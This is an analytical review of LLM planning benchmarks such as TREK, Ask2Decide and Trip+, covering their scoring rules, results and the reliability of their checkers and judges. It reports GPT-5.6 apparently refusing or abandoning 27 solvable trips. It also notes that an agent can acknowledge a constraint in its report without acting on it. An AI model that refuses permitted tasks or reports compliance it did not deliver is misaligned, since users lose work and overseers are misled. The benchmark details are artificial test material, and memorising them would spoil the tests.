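TREK has 800 tasks, of which 533 are solvable and 267 impossible. Its database lists 107,195 flights, 39,396 hotels, 55,814 attractions and 10,125 hire cars in 375 cities. The cities and airports are real, but scripts generated everything a planner can book. Because the prices, routes and opening hours never change, a program can calculate the cheapest trip and prove that a budget is too low.

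Scripts also generated the requests by filling in templates. One is for a three-day round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France "for disabled traveler, foodie, and photography", with two rooms and a budget of $8,400. In about half of the solvable tasks, the budget is 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest suitable plan. In the rest, it is 35% to 80% above that cost.

The planner can make up to 15 calls to its search and submission tools, and it can use its notebook and travel-time calculator freely.

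### Nine dimensions

A program scores each plan on up to nine dimensions, without an LLM judge. The table groups the dimensions by type of constraint and gives the pass rates for GPT-5.6, the best of the 15 models tested.

| What the program checks | Type of constraint | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every booked item exists | environmental | 94.9% |
| Visits fit opening hours and last long enough | environmental | 94.6% |
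| There is time to travel between events | environmental | 86.7% |
| The plan includes everything requested | user | 87.2% |
| It covers the destination (one-city trips) | user | 99.6% |
| It covers every destination (longer trips) | user | 90.4% |
| It stays within budget | user | 94.7% |
| It meets unstated needs | user | 46.3% |
| The planner judged correctly whether the trip was possible | either | 95.6% |

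A few of these dimensions include commonsense constraints. For example, the check for requested items also requires a bed for every night away and an activity in every city where the traveller stays.

GPT-5.6 passed every applicable dimension on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. Its score for unstated needs is almost the same, at 46.3%, but has a different denominator because it leaves out tasks that name no type of traveller, of which there are 120 among the full 800. The last row of the table covers all 800 tasks.

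### One day under the travel-time check

For two events on the same day, the program calculates the minimum travel time in minutes from the straight-line distance in kilometres:

```
by land = the larger of 45 and (15 + distance)
by air  = 180 + 60 × distance / 700
minimum = the smaller of the two
```

Land travel is faster up to about 180 km. The following day is invented, but the minimum times come from the formula.

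| Event | Time | Distance from last event | Time available | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lands | 09:40 | | | |
| Museum | 10:30–12:00 | 20 km | 50 min | 45 min |
| Cathedral | 12:30–13:30 | 2 km | 30 min | 45 min |
| Castle | 15:30–17:00 | 60 km | 120 min | 75 min |
| Hotel check-in | 18:30 | 60 km | 90 min | 75 min |

Three of the four journeys pass, so the plan scores 0.75. It fails because only a score of 1 counts as a pass. Starting the cathedral visit half an hour later would fix it.

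Most people could walk the 2 km from the museum to the cathedral in under half an hour. The 45-minute minimum applies even to two museums on the same square, so a plan can fail this check and still be physically possible. The formula can also accept an impossible trip, because it allows for air travel without checking that a flight exists.

Planners could get the exact minimum from the free calculator, and on average they did so in 54.6% of attempts. Qwen3-Next-80B used it on 95.6% of tasks but still failed the check on 93.8% of the solvable ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that such models have trouble with scheduling itself. That is a reasonable reading, but a plan also fails if a booking has no valid time.

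### From "with children" to a baby cot

TREK has 13 traveller types, and a request can name up to three. Each type comes with a list of facilities for hotels and attractions, and most have one for hire cars. The foodie type has a minimum restaurant rating for hotels instead of a facility list. These are the lists for three of the types:

| Type | Hotel | Attraction | Hire car |
|---|---|---|---|
| With children | child-friendly rooms, baby cots, pushchair storage, changing tables, nursing rooms | family toilets, nursing rooms | child seats, child locks |
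| Disabled traveler | accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms or bathrooms, Braille signs | ramps, lifts, wheelchair hire, accessible toilets | wheelchair space, hand controls, accessible vehicles |
| Business travelers | fast Wi-Fi, business centre, meeting rooms, laundry, printing | fast Wi-Fi | onboard Wi-Fi |

A hotel or attraction needs only one facility from the relevant list to count as a match. For a family visiting two cities, the program looks in each city for a hotel with a facility such as baby cots, and for at least one attraction with family toilets or a nursing room. The plan passes only if the program finds both in each city.

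The request states the traveller type and leaves only the facilities unstated. The instructions also tell planners that the traveller's description is a requirement and affects the score, and the search tools can filter by facility. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test whether a planner can infer a need from an indirect remark, such as one about a grandmother's trouble with stairs.

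### Results for 15 models

The median model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, fully succeeded on 6.6% of the solvable tasks. The table covers nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Full success, solvable trips | Unstated needs met | Travel times possible | Impossible trips refused for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 46.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 26.9% | 49.3% | 93.6% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 27.8% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
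| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 17.4% | 44.5% | 75.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 91.0% |
| Nova-2-Lite | 2.6% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 23.2% |
| Nova-Pro | 0.0% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.6's lead is far too large to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 41.9% to 50.4%). It also used fewer tokens per task than most of the other models, about 46,000 compared with 324,000 for Nova-2-Lite.

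These appear to be the only published results for TREK. They include no Claude models, which were unavailable where the researchers ran the tests, and no models as recent as the GPT-6 family. The strongest current models would probably score higher.

### Are unstated needs the main bottleneck?

Unstated needs were the most frequently failed dimension for 13 of the 15 models, and the second most frequent, after travel time, for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Qi and colleagues call them the "universal bottleneck", but "universal" is misleading for every model except GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 passed both scheduling checks on 86% of tasks, so its success rate could have been that high without failures on unstated needs. The other 14 models each passed the travel-time check on less than half of the solvable tasks, so they would have stayed below 50% even if they had met every unstated need.

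This dimension is also harder to pass because a plan must satisfy every combination of traveller type, city and category. If a request names two traveller types and two cities, hotels and attractions alone create eight combinations. A planner that satisfied each one 91% of the time would pass all eight on only 47% of such requests, assuming independent failures. GPT-5.6's 46.3% could therefore reflect occasional misses rather than a habit of ignoring the traveller. This is probably only part of the explanation, because passing the travel-time dimension also requires every journey in the plan to work, and GPT-5.6 passed that dimension much more often.

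A more basic problem is that the list may not match what the traveller needs. A family with a ten-year-old and a twelve-year-old doesn't need a baby cot or a nursing room. They might enjoy a zoo, but the plan fails if the zoo is the only attraction planned for that city and has neither family toilets nor a nursing room. Similarly, a business traveller's plan can fail because a cathedral has no fast Wi-Fi. The list also leaves out amenities that families want. Qi's team cites a finding that 70% of families care about children's amenities such as play areas and supervised entertainment, but the hotel list includes neither.

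The lists can also be too lenient. Since one facility is enough, a hotel with Braille signs but no lift would be accepted for a "disabled traveler" who uses a wheelchair. The 46.3% may therefore include plans that don't meet the traveller's needs and exclude some that do.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources establish that each type of traveller exists, but not that such travellers need these particular facilities, which they chose because a program can check them. An earlier version treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including "disabled traveler" with "nightlife enthusiast". The team dropped those rules after finding thousands of places in the database that suited both types in each pair, and kept only the contradictions it considered real, such as a couple's trip for a woman travelling alone.

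Better lists would help, but any fixed list will fit some travellers badly. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), which draws on interviews with travellers and travel agents, describes people's needs as complex and evolving. A planner could often find out what travellers need by asking them, but TREK instructs its planners never to ask the user anything.

### What the reference plans prove

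Each solvable task has a reference plan that gets full marks. Ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry rated these plans for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and the team revised plans that scored poorly. Qi and colleagues argue that because full marks are achievable, any shortfall comes from the planner rather than from strict scoring.

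The reference plans show that a suitable combination of bookings exists for every solvable task, so a low score on those tasks can't be explained by, for example, a city having no hotel that matches the list. But they don't show that a planner, or a person, could infer the list from the words "with children". A fairer test of that would be to give travel agents the same requests and tools, without the lists, and score their plans with the same program.

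The team also adjusted at least one rule to fit the reference plans. In those plans, 26% of the timed visits were shorter than the database's minimum lengths, so the program caps the required minimum at 60 minutes. The change seems sensible, but it means the perfect scores partly reflect how the team set the rules.

Qi and colleagues leave human ratings of the tested models' plans to future work. People may often disagree with TREK's rules. *TripScore* (2025), which combines several measures of a travel plan into one score, reports only 60.75% agreement between its evaluator and travel experts, though TREK's rules are different and might do better or worse.

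A simpler experiment would put the facility lists in the planner's instructions. If GPT-5.6's score for unstated needs then rose to about 90%, its main difficulty would have been guessing which facilities the designers had in mind. If the score barely changed, the main difficulty would be finding and booking suitable places in every city, perhaps because of the tight budgets. Comparing the existing scores for tight and loose budgets would help test whether budgets are the cause.

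### Refusing an impossible trip

The 267 impossible tasks are divided equally among three causes:

- *route*: no direct flight connects two of the cities, as with Addis Ababa and Fort-de-France;
- *missing entity*: the request insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that isn't in the database;
- *budget*: even the cheapest possible trip costs too much.

Some of these trips are impossible only under TREK's rules. A real traveller could change planes on the way to Fort-de-France, but every TREK request excludes connecting flights. The scoring program determines why a trip is impossible and gives credit only if the planner refuses and names the same reason. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for smart-home assistants, also requires the right reason but uses an LLM judge, which can accept a differently worded explanation.

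GPT-5.6 gave the right refusal on 97.0% of these tasks, and the median was 84.3%. Planners did much worse on household instructions that named absent objects, and on the impossible tasks in the classical planning tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. The classical tests used older models, but reasoning models have struggled with such problems too. The same paper cites an earlier result in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

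Impossibility is easier to detect in TREK than in Blocksworld, where no single search can show that a goal is out of reach. TREK's instructions list the three possible causes and tell the planner to look up a place by name before declaring it missing. An empty flight search is then enough to show that a route doesn't exist, and a failed lookup is enough to show that a hotel doesn't. Only the budget cases require showing that every possible plan is too expensive, though the budget is always at least 5% below the minimum cost. Separate scores for the three causes would show whether planners find the budget cases harder.

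Newer models may also be better at handling impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 failed 23.5% of the impossible software tasks from Cheng and colleagues, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 in TREK. But GPT-OSS-120B failed 24.3% of the impossible tasks in each test. TREK's standard is stricter, since a refusal for the wrong reason also fails, so the matching figures don't prove that the tests are equally hard. However, they suggest that TREK's design accounts for only part of GPT-5.6's high score.

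A planner can also refuse too readily. GPT-5.6 misjudged whether a trip was possible on 35 of the 800 tasks (4.4%). Eight of these were impossible trips, which leaves 27 solvable ones that it apparently refused or never planned. It also failed the check that every item exists on 27 solvable tasks, and it failed both the opening-hours and travel-time checks on 27 tasks. These are probably the same trips, each with an empty plan that failed every check. If so, GPT-5.6 invented few or no bookings, and most of its apparent budget failures were failures to produce a plan.

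No trip in TREK is impossible because of an unstated need. Every solvable request has suitable facilities somewhere in the database, so a planner never has to tell a wheelchair user that a city has no accessible hotel. Qi and colleagues suggest adding other causes of impossibility, such as conflicting opening hours. Including trips that are impossible because a facility is missing would test whether a planner can recognise a need and report that it can't be met, rather than take the easier option of booking an unsuitable hotel.

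## Ask2Decide and Trip+: constraints the planner must ask about

Unlike TREK, the benchmarks Ask2Decide and *Trip+* let planners ask questions. Ask2Decide, presented in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether planners ask about the facts that matter. *Trip+* tests whether a planner chooses correctly between planning, asking and reporting that no plan exists.

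### Facts that only the operator knows

Ask2Decide has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling a workshop. The planner receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts about the day that are missing or wrong in the records, for example that a lorry has broken down or a nurse's certificate has lapsed. Many of these facts are environmental constraints, but some are user requirements, such as a hotel chain's new order for 600 kg of sweets. The benchmark doesn't score the two kinds separately.

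The operator answers only questions about particular objects. For example, the operator will answer "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not "Any other constraints?" The operator can send up to 15 messages. The main score depends on the planner's first plan, which the planner can then revise up to twice.

### One morning's rides

In one task, the operator wants a plan that covers the morning's door-to-door rides with two vehicles and the shortest total distance. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today the deadline is 10:00. The times and distances below are invented, but the 35.3% increase follows from the task's published figures.

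| Plan | Vehicle 1 back | Vehicle 2 back | Distance | If the 10:00 deadline applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the fact | 11:20 | 09:45 | 100 km | impossible |
| Made with the fact | 09:50 | 10:30 | 135.3 km | best plan |

To measure how much the fact matters, an optimisation solver finds the best plan with and without it. A plan's loss is 1 if it is infeasible. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing the fact is then:

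```
regret = minimum over all plans of
         max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)
```

The 100 km plan has a loss of 0 if the records are right, but 1 if the earlier deadline applies. The 135.3 km plan has losses of 0.353 and 0 in the same two cases. A planner that doesn't know which deadline applies is safest with the longer plan, so the regret is 0.353.

The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The same plan is best with or without this deadline, so its regret is zero, even though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a "twin" and use 95 of them as controls. A planner could tell which deadline matters by drafting a plan first. The draft keeps vehicle 1 out until 11:20, so an earlier deadline for that vehicle would ruin it.

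The value of a fact also depends on what else the planner knows. Once it has all the other facts, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride rises to 0.141, from zero on its own. A fact that lowers the best possible profit doesn't always change the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts that profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

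In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) withhold 178 requirements from 100 similar problems, but they use annotations to grade how important each requirement is. A solver would grade importance more exactly, but it needs a complete mathematical model of the problem, and nobody has one for a task like opening a jar of pickles. The team also records silent assumptions, such as when a planner assumes, without checking, that every delivery route returns to the depot.

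### Planning with the facts and finding them

Tang and colleagues tested four models, whose first plans were infeasible on 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing and on 5–28% when the planner had all the facts. The table shows the results with facts missing.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Facts that matter, learned | Twins learned | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
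| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

Comparing the two conditions separates how well the models reason with known constraints from how well they find them. On the 16 easiest tasks, the models had almost no loss when given every fact, so nearly all their failures came from facts they hadn't found. On the 17 tasks in the main set of large problems, both finding the constraints and reasoning with them were harder, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 even when given every fact.

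The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins before their first plan. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap for each model, so this slight preference for the facts that mattered is uncertain. It disappeared on the large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

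Some of the difficulty comes from the ban on general questions. A real dispatcher asked whether anything was different today would probably mention the deadline. The ban is a sensible way to test whether planners can work out what they need to ask, but the scores probably understate what the models could learn from a helpful colleague.

Planners also need to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at fixed points during long software tasks. In one set of tasks, supplying a missing goal a tenth of the way through raised the success rate from 40% to 78%, but supplying it 70% of the way through made no difference. Constraints stayed useful for longer. In coding tasks, the success rate was 81% when the constraint was supplied early, 68% when it was supplied near the end and 56% when it was never supplied. When models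 could choose to ask, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

### People who just say no

In Ask2Decide's human study, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks. They could see the hidden facts and use the software to check whether a plan would work. Even so, 43% of their replies to wrong plans rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A simulated user with a simple prompt left out the fact in 7% of such replies.

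People often reject a plan without saying why, so a test whose simulated user states every violation gives planners an explanation they often wouldn't get from real people. AdaPlanBench's simulated user comes close to this, because it always names at least some of the constraints a plan has broken. Its planners never have to work out why the user rejected a plan, so their scores may overstate how well they would do in real conversations.

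The size of this effect is uncertain. In the human study, 7.6% of final plans were infeasible with people and 6.1% with the simple simulated user, so the missing explanations seem to have done little harm overall. The planner, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could ask more questions and try again. Its first plans were infeasible less often with people (32.9% against 48.5%), perhaps because people revealed slightly more facts per reply. The participants were also playing a role, and a real dispatcher with drivers waiting might explain more or have less patience.

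Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. The results for the four models come from this version.

Larger studies of customer service also found differences between people and simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated users gave more details at the start and complained less. The same AI agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users.

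The error can also run the other way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated user. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Some of that second difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, since a few would probably have succeeded in a sixth simulated run.

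### Plan, ask or refuse

*Trip+* has 153 conversations about trips in China, with 570 messages from travellers. The planner sees a profile of the traveller and can look up transport, hotels, restaurants, attractions and weather. After each message, it must choose one of three responses:

- *plan*: give a complete, updated itinerary, which is the default;
- *ask*: request a decision that only the traveller can make, for example if they say "change the restaurant" without saying which meal;
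- *report infeasibility*: show that no plan meets the requirements, but only if the traveller has allowed that answer.

If a traveller has a fixed date and a budget below the cheapest fare, the planner should ask which of the two can change. If the traveller has already said that neither can change and wants no more questions, the planner should report that the trip is impossible. It shouldn't ask about anything it can look up, such as opening hours.

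A wrong choice of response ends the evaluation of that message. If the planner correctly chooses to ask, it gets full credit whatever it asks. The travellers' messages are also written in advance, so the next one may clear up the confusion even if the planner asked about something else. *Trip+* therefore measures whether planners know when to ask, but not whether they know what to ask, which Ask2Decide does measure.

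The next table gives scores for five of the 18 models. The requirement and preference scores cover only messages where the planner correctly chose to plan. All scores except those for choice of response are averages over individual checks, so they don't show how many itineraries were fully acceptable.

| Model | Right response | New requests met | Earlier wishes kept | Requirements met | Preference score |
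|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85% | 74% | 77% | 90% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87% | 72% | 73% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 56% | 55% | 81% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% | 44% | 38% | 72% | 66% |

Qwen3.6-27B has the highest preference score of all 18 models, but it chose the right response only 56% of the time. The score excludes many of the messages the model handled badly, so it is weak evidence that the model serves travellers well.

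One sample itinerary shows how a plan can follow an instruction and still be unappealing. A couple flying from Beijing to Shenzhen with a budget of 5,400 to 7,200 yuan asked to add a botanical garden on the third day. The revised plan included the garden and stayed within budget at 6,555 yuan, but four of its six meals were at the same duck porridge shop, one of them after a 74-minute taxi ride from the coast.

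### Keeping earlier wishes

Gemini-3.1-Pro did best at keeping travellers' earlier wishes, but when they kept changing their requirements, its score for keeping earlier ones fell to 71% by the fourth message. When events such as bad weather or a closure disrupted the trip, it usually recognised that the plan had to change, choosing the right response 90% of the time, but it met only 60% of the new conditions.

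The hardest point was the third message of the longest conversations, when an unclear request followed one earlier change. The model chose the right response 78% of the time and met 41% of the new demands.

Its low preference score comes mainly from comfort and pace, where it scored 39%. A plan for a traveller who likes a relaxed pace loses marks if a day ends after 21:00 or has no scheduled rest. The planner sees the traveller's profile but not these limits. The designers used tourism research to choose what to check but set the limits themselves, so real travellers might be happier with some of these plans than the scores suggest.

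### Conditions that travellers would trade away

Asking is also limited because people may not know what they would accept until they see it. To test this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 88 TravelPlanner requests in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* Each simulated user starts with a few conditions. They would relax one in return for something else, but another is a deal-breaker, and the planner isn't told which.

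One couple wants to drive or fly from Newark to Savannah. Their conditions are:

- restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average;
- lodging rated at least 3.0, which is the deal-breaker;
- a total cost of no more than $1,400.

The couple cares most about cheap meals, but they haven't mentioned this. Only 20 possible plans meet the stated conditions, and the couple would accept seven of them. They would also accept more than 50,000 plans that break a condition. If the planner allows up to six cuisines when meals average $56 or less, it can choose from 2,680 plans, and the couple would accept 81% of them.

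Across the 88 trips, Gemini 3.6 Flash found an acceptable plan 12% of the time using the stated conditions and 55% of the time once the researchers added the right trade-off. A planner that treats a negotiable condition as a requirement can therefore miss acceptable plans for many trips. Zhang and colleagues kept only requests where a trade-off would help, so these figures don't measure how often real travellers rule out plans they would like.

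The researchers then had the same model look for trade-offs itself, with ten chances to get feedback. When it could only ask about preferences, its revised conditions led to an acceptable plan 22% of the time. When it showed the user plans that broke the stated conditions, the figure was 35%. But each question could cover only one feature, so the model couldn't ask whether the couple would accept more cuisines for cheaper meals. The result supports showing plans over asking narrow questions, and a planner that could ask about trade-offs directly might do better.

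## How far the checks can be trusted

In three runs of 50 trip-planning problems from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 98.4% and GPT-5.4 averaged 5.3%. Two strong models are unlikely to differ that much in their ability to put a few cities in order. La Malfa and colleagues published these scores in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (December 2025, later revised). They inspected the problems by hand and found faults in the answer key.

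### Natural Plan's answer key

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, give the example of a 14-day trip with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest. The traveller wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between Reykjavik and London and between London and Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days, so the trip fits only if each travel day counts as a day in both cities:

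| City | Travel day counts in both cities | Travel day counts only in the city of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | days 1–7 | days 1–7 |
| London | days 7–10 | days 8–11 |
| Bucharest | days 10–14 | days 12–16 |

The request doesn't include this rule. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only in the city of departure, which lowers their scores. GPT-5.4 probably does the same. A careful planner could infer the rule, since the trip doesn't fit otherwise. Even so, the 5.3% is poor evidence about GPT-5.4's planning in general, because the model scored 85.3% on Natural Plan's meeting problems.

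When Zheng and colleagues increased the number of solved examples from one to 800, Gemini 1.5 Pro's trip-planning score rose from 2.7% to 39.9%. Some of that gain may have come from learning how the benchmark counts days, since the solved examples would reveal that rule.

Zheng and colleagues intended each trip to have only one solution, and they accept a plan only if it matches the stored one. But La Malfa's team found calendar problems with several valid times, and *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reports many valid itineraries that don't match the answer key. One of its sample trips includes two days each in Prague and Budapest, between Tallinn and Bucharest. Prague has to come first because there is no direct flight from Tallinn to Budapest. If that flight existed, either order would work, but an answer key with one itinerary would match only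 one of them.

The same paper replaces exact matching with a program that tests each constraint. Two of the researchers reviewed its verdicts on 100 itineraries and found them completely correct for 95. The verdicts on the other five had minor errors, such as a misread constraint.

### The same plans, judged three times

La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge each plan against the stored answer. To test its consistency, they had it judge the same GPT-5.4 plans three times. On the meeting problems, the highest and lowest scores differed by 12 percentage points. Across seven sets of problems, the average difference was 6.8 points. More verdicts may have changed between runs than the scores reflect, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right.

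GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash differed by less than one point on the meeting problems, so the judge's instability could easily reverse their order. The same judge scored the paper's PlanBench plans, although once those plans were in PDDL, a validator could check them exactly.

A stronger judge may be more consistent. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether software agents follow written procedures, two runs of a GPT-5.5 judge differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions. Each run agreed with people about 96% of the time.

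A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still be poor at detecting violations. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints from general instructions, such as writing exactly two sentences. The judges had to decide whether a response met each constraint fully, partly or not at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, matching the human labels 85.8% of the time. But people had labelled 555 of the constraints as fully met, so a judge that always gave that answer would have scored 85.0%. The tested judges often gave full credit when a response met a constraint only partly.

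The researchers also ran each judge five times on the same responses. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.7% of the constraints, compared with 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning.

### A perfect plan with 41 constraints

Small error rates add up when a judge has a long list to check. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each satisfied constraint 1% of the time, and its errors are independent. AdaPlanBench's middle level has about 41 constraints per task, so the chance that a perfect plan passes is:

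```
0.99^41 = 0.66
```

The judge would reject the other 34% of perfect plans. This figure is calculated, not measured. AdaPlanBench's own judges probably do better, since they found exactly the same violations as people on about 90% of the turns that Liu and colleagues checked. If errors were independent across 41 constraints, 90% agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 0.26% per constraint. A false flag also matters less in AdaPlanBench than in a single-attempt test, because the planner can usually try again.

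Such a judge is more likely to reject a good plan when the list of constraints is longer. If it wrongly flags 1% of satisfied constraints, it would reject 19% of perfect plans at AdaPlanBench's low level and 55% at its high level. Some of the fall in scores as constraints accumulate could therefore come from the judge. Longer lists don't make it more lenient on bad plans, because a plan that breaks one constraint passes only if the judge misses that violation.

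Researchers can measure false flags and missed violations separately. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, gave its judge two examples for each of 109 criteria, one that met the criterion and one with a deliberate error. Over three runs, the judge wrongly flagged 0.31% of the good examples and missed 3.4% of the errors. It was right in at least two of the three runs on 217 of the 218 examples. A majority vote would therefore have removed nearly all its mistakes, but voting helps less when a judge makes the same mistake every time.

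### Language models that verify plans

Newer models can be very accurate judges when the rules are explicit. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o, which rejected about a third of the valid plans.

Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description, which a model checker then tested. With GPT-5, 6.9% of the translations were unusable, and the verdicts on the rest were right 95.9% of the time. Although the model checker is exact, adding it made the results worse because the translation introduced errors.

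A validator can check PlanBench's plans, so household tasks are a better test of whether judges are needed. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on action sequences from people doing simulated household tasks. The judges looked for unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps. This table compares two of the judges with a rule-based checker.

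| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Rule-based checker | 22% | 71% |

Better rules might narrow the gap, but someone would have to anticipate each kind of mistake, such as slicing bread but never assembling the sandwich. The judges also made mistakes. In a task to set a dinner table, one wrongly flagged the step of picking up a plate again after putting it down.

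*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines a language model with formal logic. It translates an instruction into a logical formula, then has the model examine each step of a plan alongside the neighbouring steps. The model can keep, move or remove the step, or add a missing one before it. In a plan for making tea, for example, it should remove a second "pour tea" step and insert one for adding a tea bag. The best F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.65 out of 1.

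The logic contributed little. Without it, the corrected plans' average similarity to the reference plans fell from 0.183 to 0.178. Without the language model's check, it fell to 0.072. The formula for the tea example may explain why:

```
eventually(heat water) and eventually(add tea) and eventually(serve)
```

It requires all three steps but not their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

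VerifyLLM's scores also share a weakness with Natural Plan's answer key, because both depend on how closely a plan matches one reference plan. VerifyLLM counts ordering errors by comparing the two plans position by position, so one harmless extra step at the start can make every later step count as an error.

### When no rule can express the constraint

A rule script needs a list of hot tools to check plans against a user's worry about high heat, and a planner may suggest a tool that isn't on the list. A judge can assess both the tool and how the plan uses it, across thousands of plans that people wouldn't have time to read. For constraints like this, a judge with a measured error rate is better than a script that leaves the constraint out.

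Judges tend to be less reliable on the questions where they are most needed. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of map assistants, found that its judge agreed with people less on unstated needs than on stated ones. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), repeated scores varied more for plan quality than for tool choice.

Judges may also be too lenient about constraints that an agent mentions but doesn't follow. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a coding benchmark, the judge was more lenient than people when an agent acknowledged a constraint in its report but didn't act on it. A judge of household plans could make the same mistake with a plan that includes a promise to avoid high heat but then uses a steamer. A language model may be especially unreliable at checking its own plans, because it can justify an unsafe plan it has written, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns.

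### Exact rules that measure the wrong thing

A rule script gives the same result every time, so running it again won't reveal a mistake. Its input may be wrong. For example, the language model that prepares TravelPlanner's plans for checking can garble a restaurant's name. The script may also count in a way that readers don't expect. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes two ways to count successful meetings in Natural Plan. Suppose a traveller arrives too late for the second of five meetings, but the other four are valid on their own. The permissive count is four, but the strict count is one because it stops at the first error.

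A rule can also be a poor substitute for the need it represents. *WorldTravel* treats places with many stairs and no lift as unsuitable for older people and children, then expresses such needs as limits on time and cost. A plan could meet those limits and still include a bell tower climb for a 30-year-old with a bad knee. The facility lists that Qi and colleagues use in TREK have a similar problem. People could find such faults by rating samples of passing and failing plans.

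### Checkers, errors and models

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. None of the tests below appears to have published scores for them. Ask2Decide comes closest, with scores for GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models would probably score higher on most of these tests, so the checkers' errors would matter more. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of perfect plans, a perfect planner will score only about 95%, and small differences between models near that level will mean little.

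| Test | Type of checker | Known error or weakness | Newest models scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | validator, or an LLM judge in the newest runs | the judge's verdicts vary between runs | GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash |
| LexiCon | simulator | replaces misformatted actions with the closest legal spelling | GPT-5 |
| HEAL | comparison with a list of objects | counts some harmless mentions as invented objects | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
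| CostBench | exact match with the cheapest sequence | treats tiny extra costs as failures | GPT-5 |
| Natural Plan | answer key | counts travel days twice and rejects some valid plans | GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash |
| TravelPlanner | rule script | a language model may garble the plan before the check | GPT-5 |
| ChinaTravel | formulas and database checks | the budget formula relies on prices listed in the plan | DeepSeek-V3 |
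| WorldTravel | rule script | could reject a second valid timetable | GPT-5.2 |
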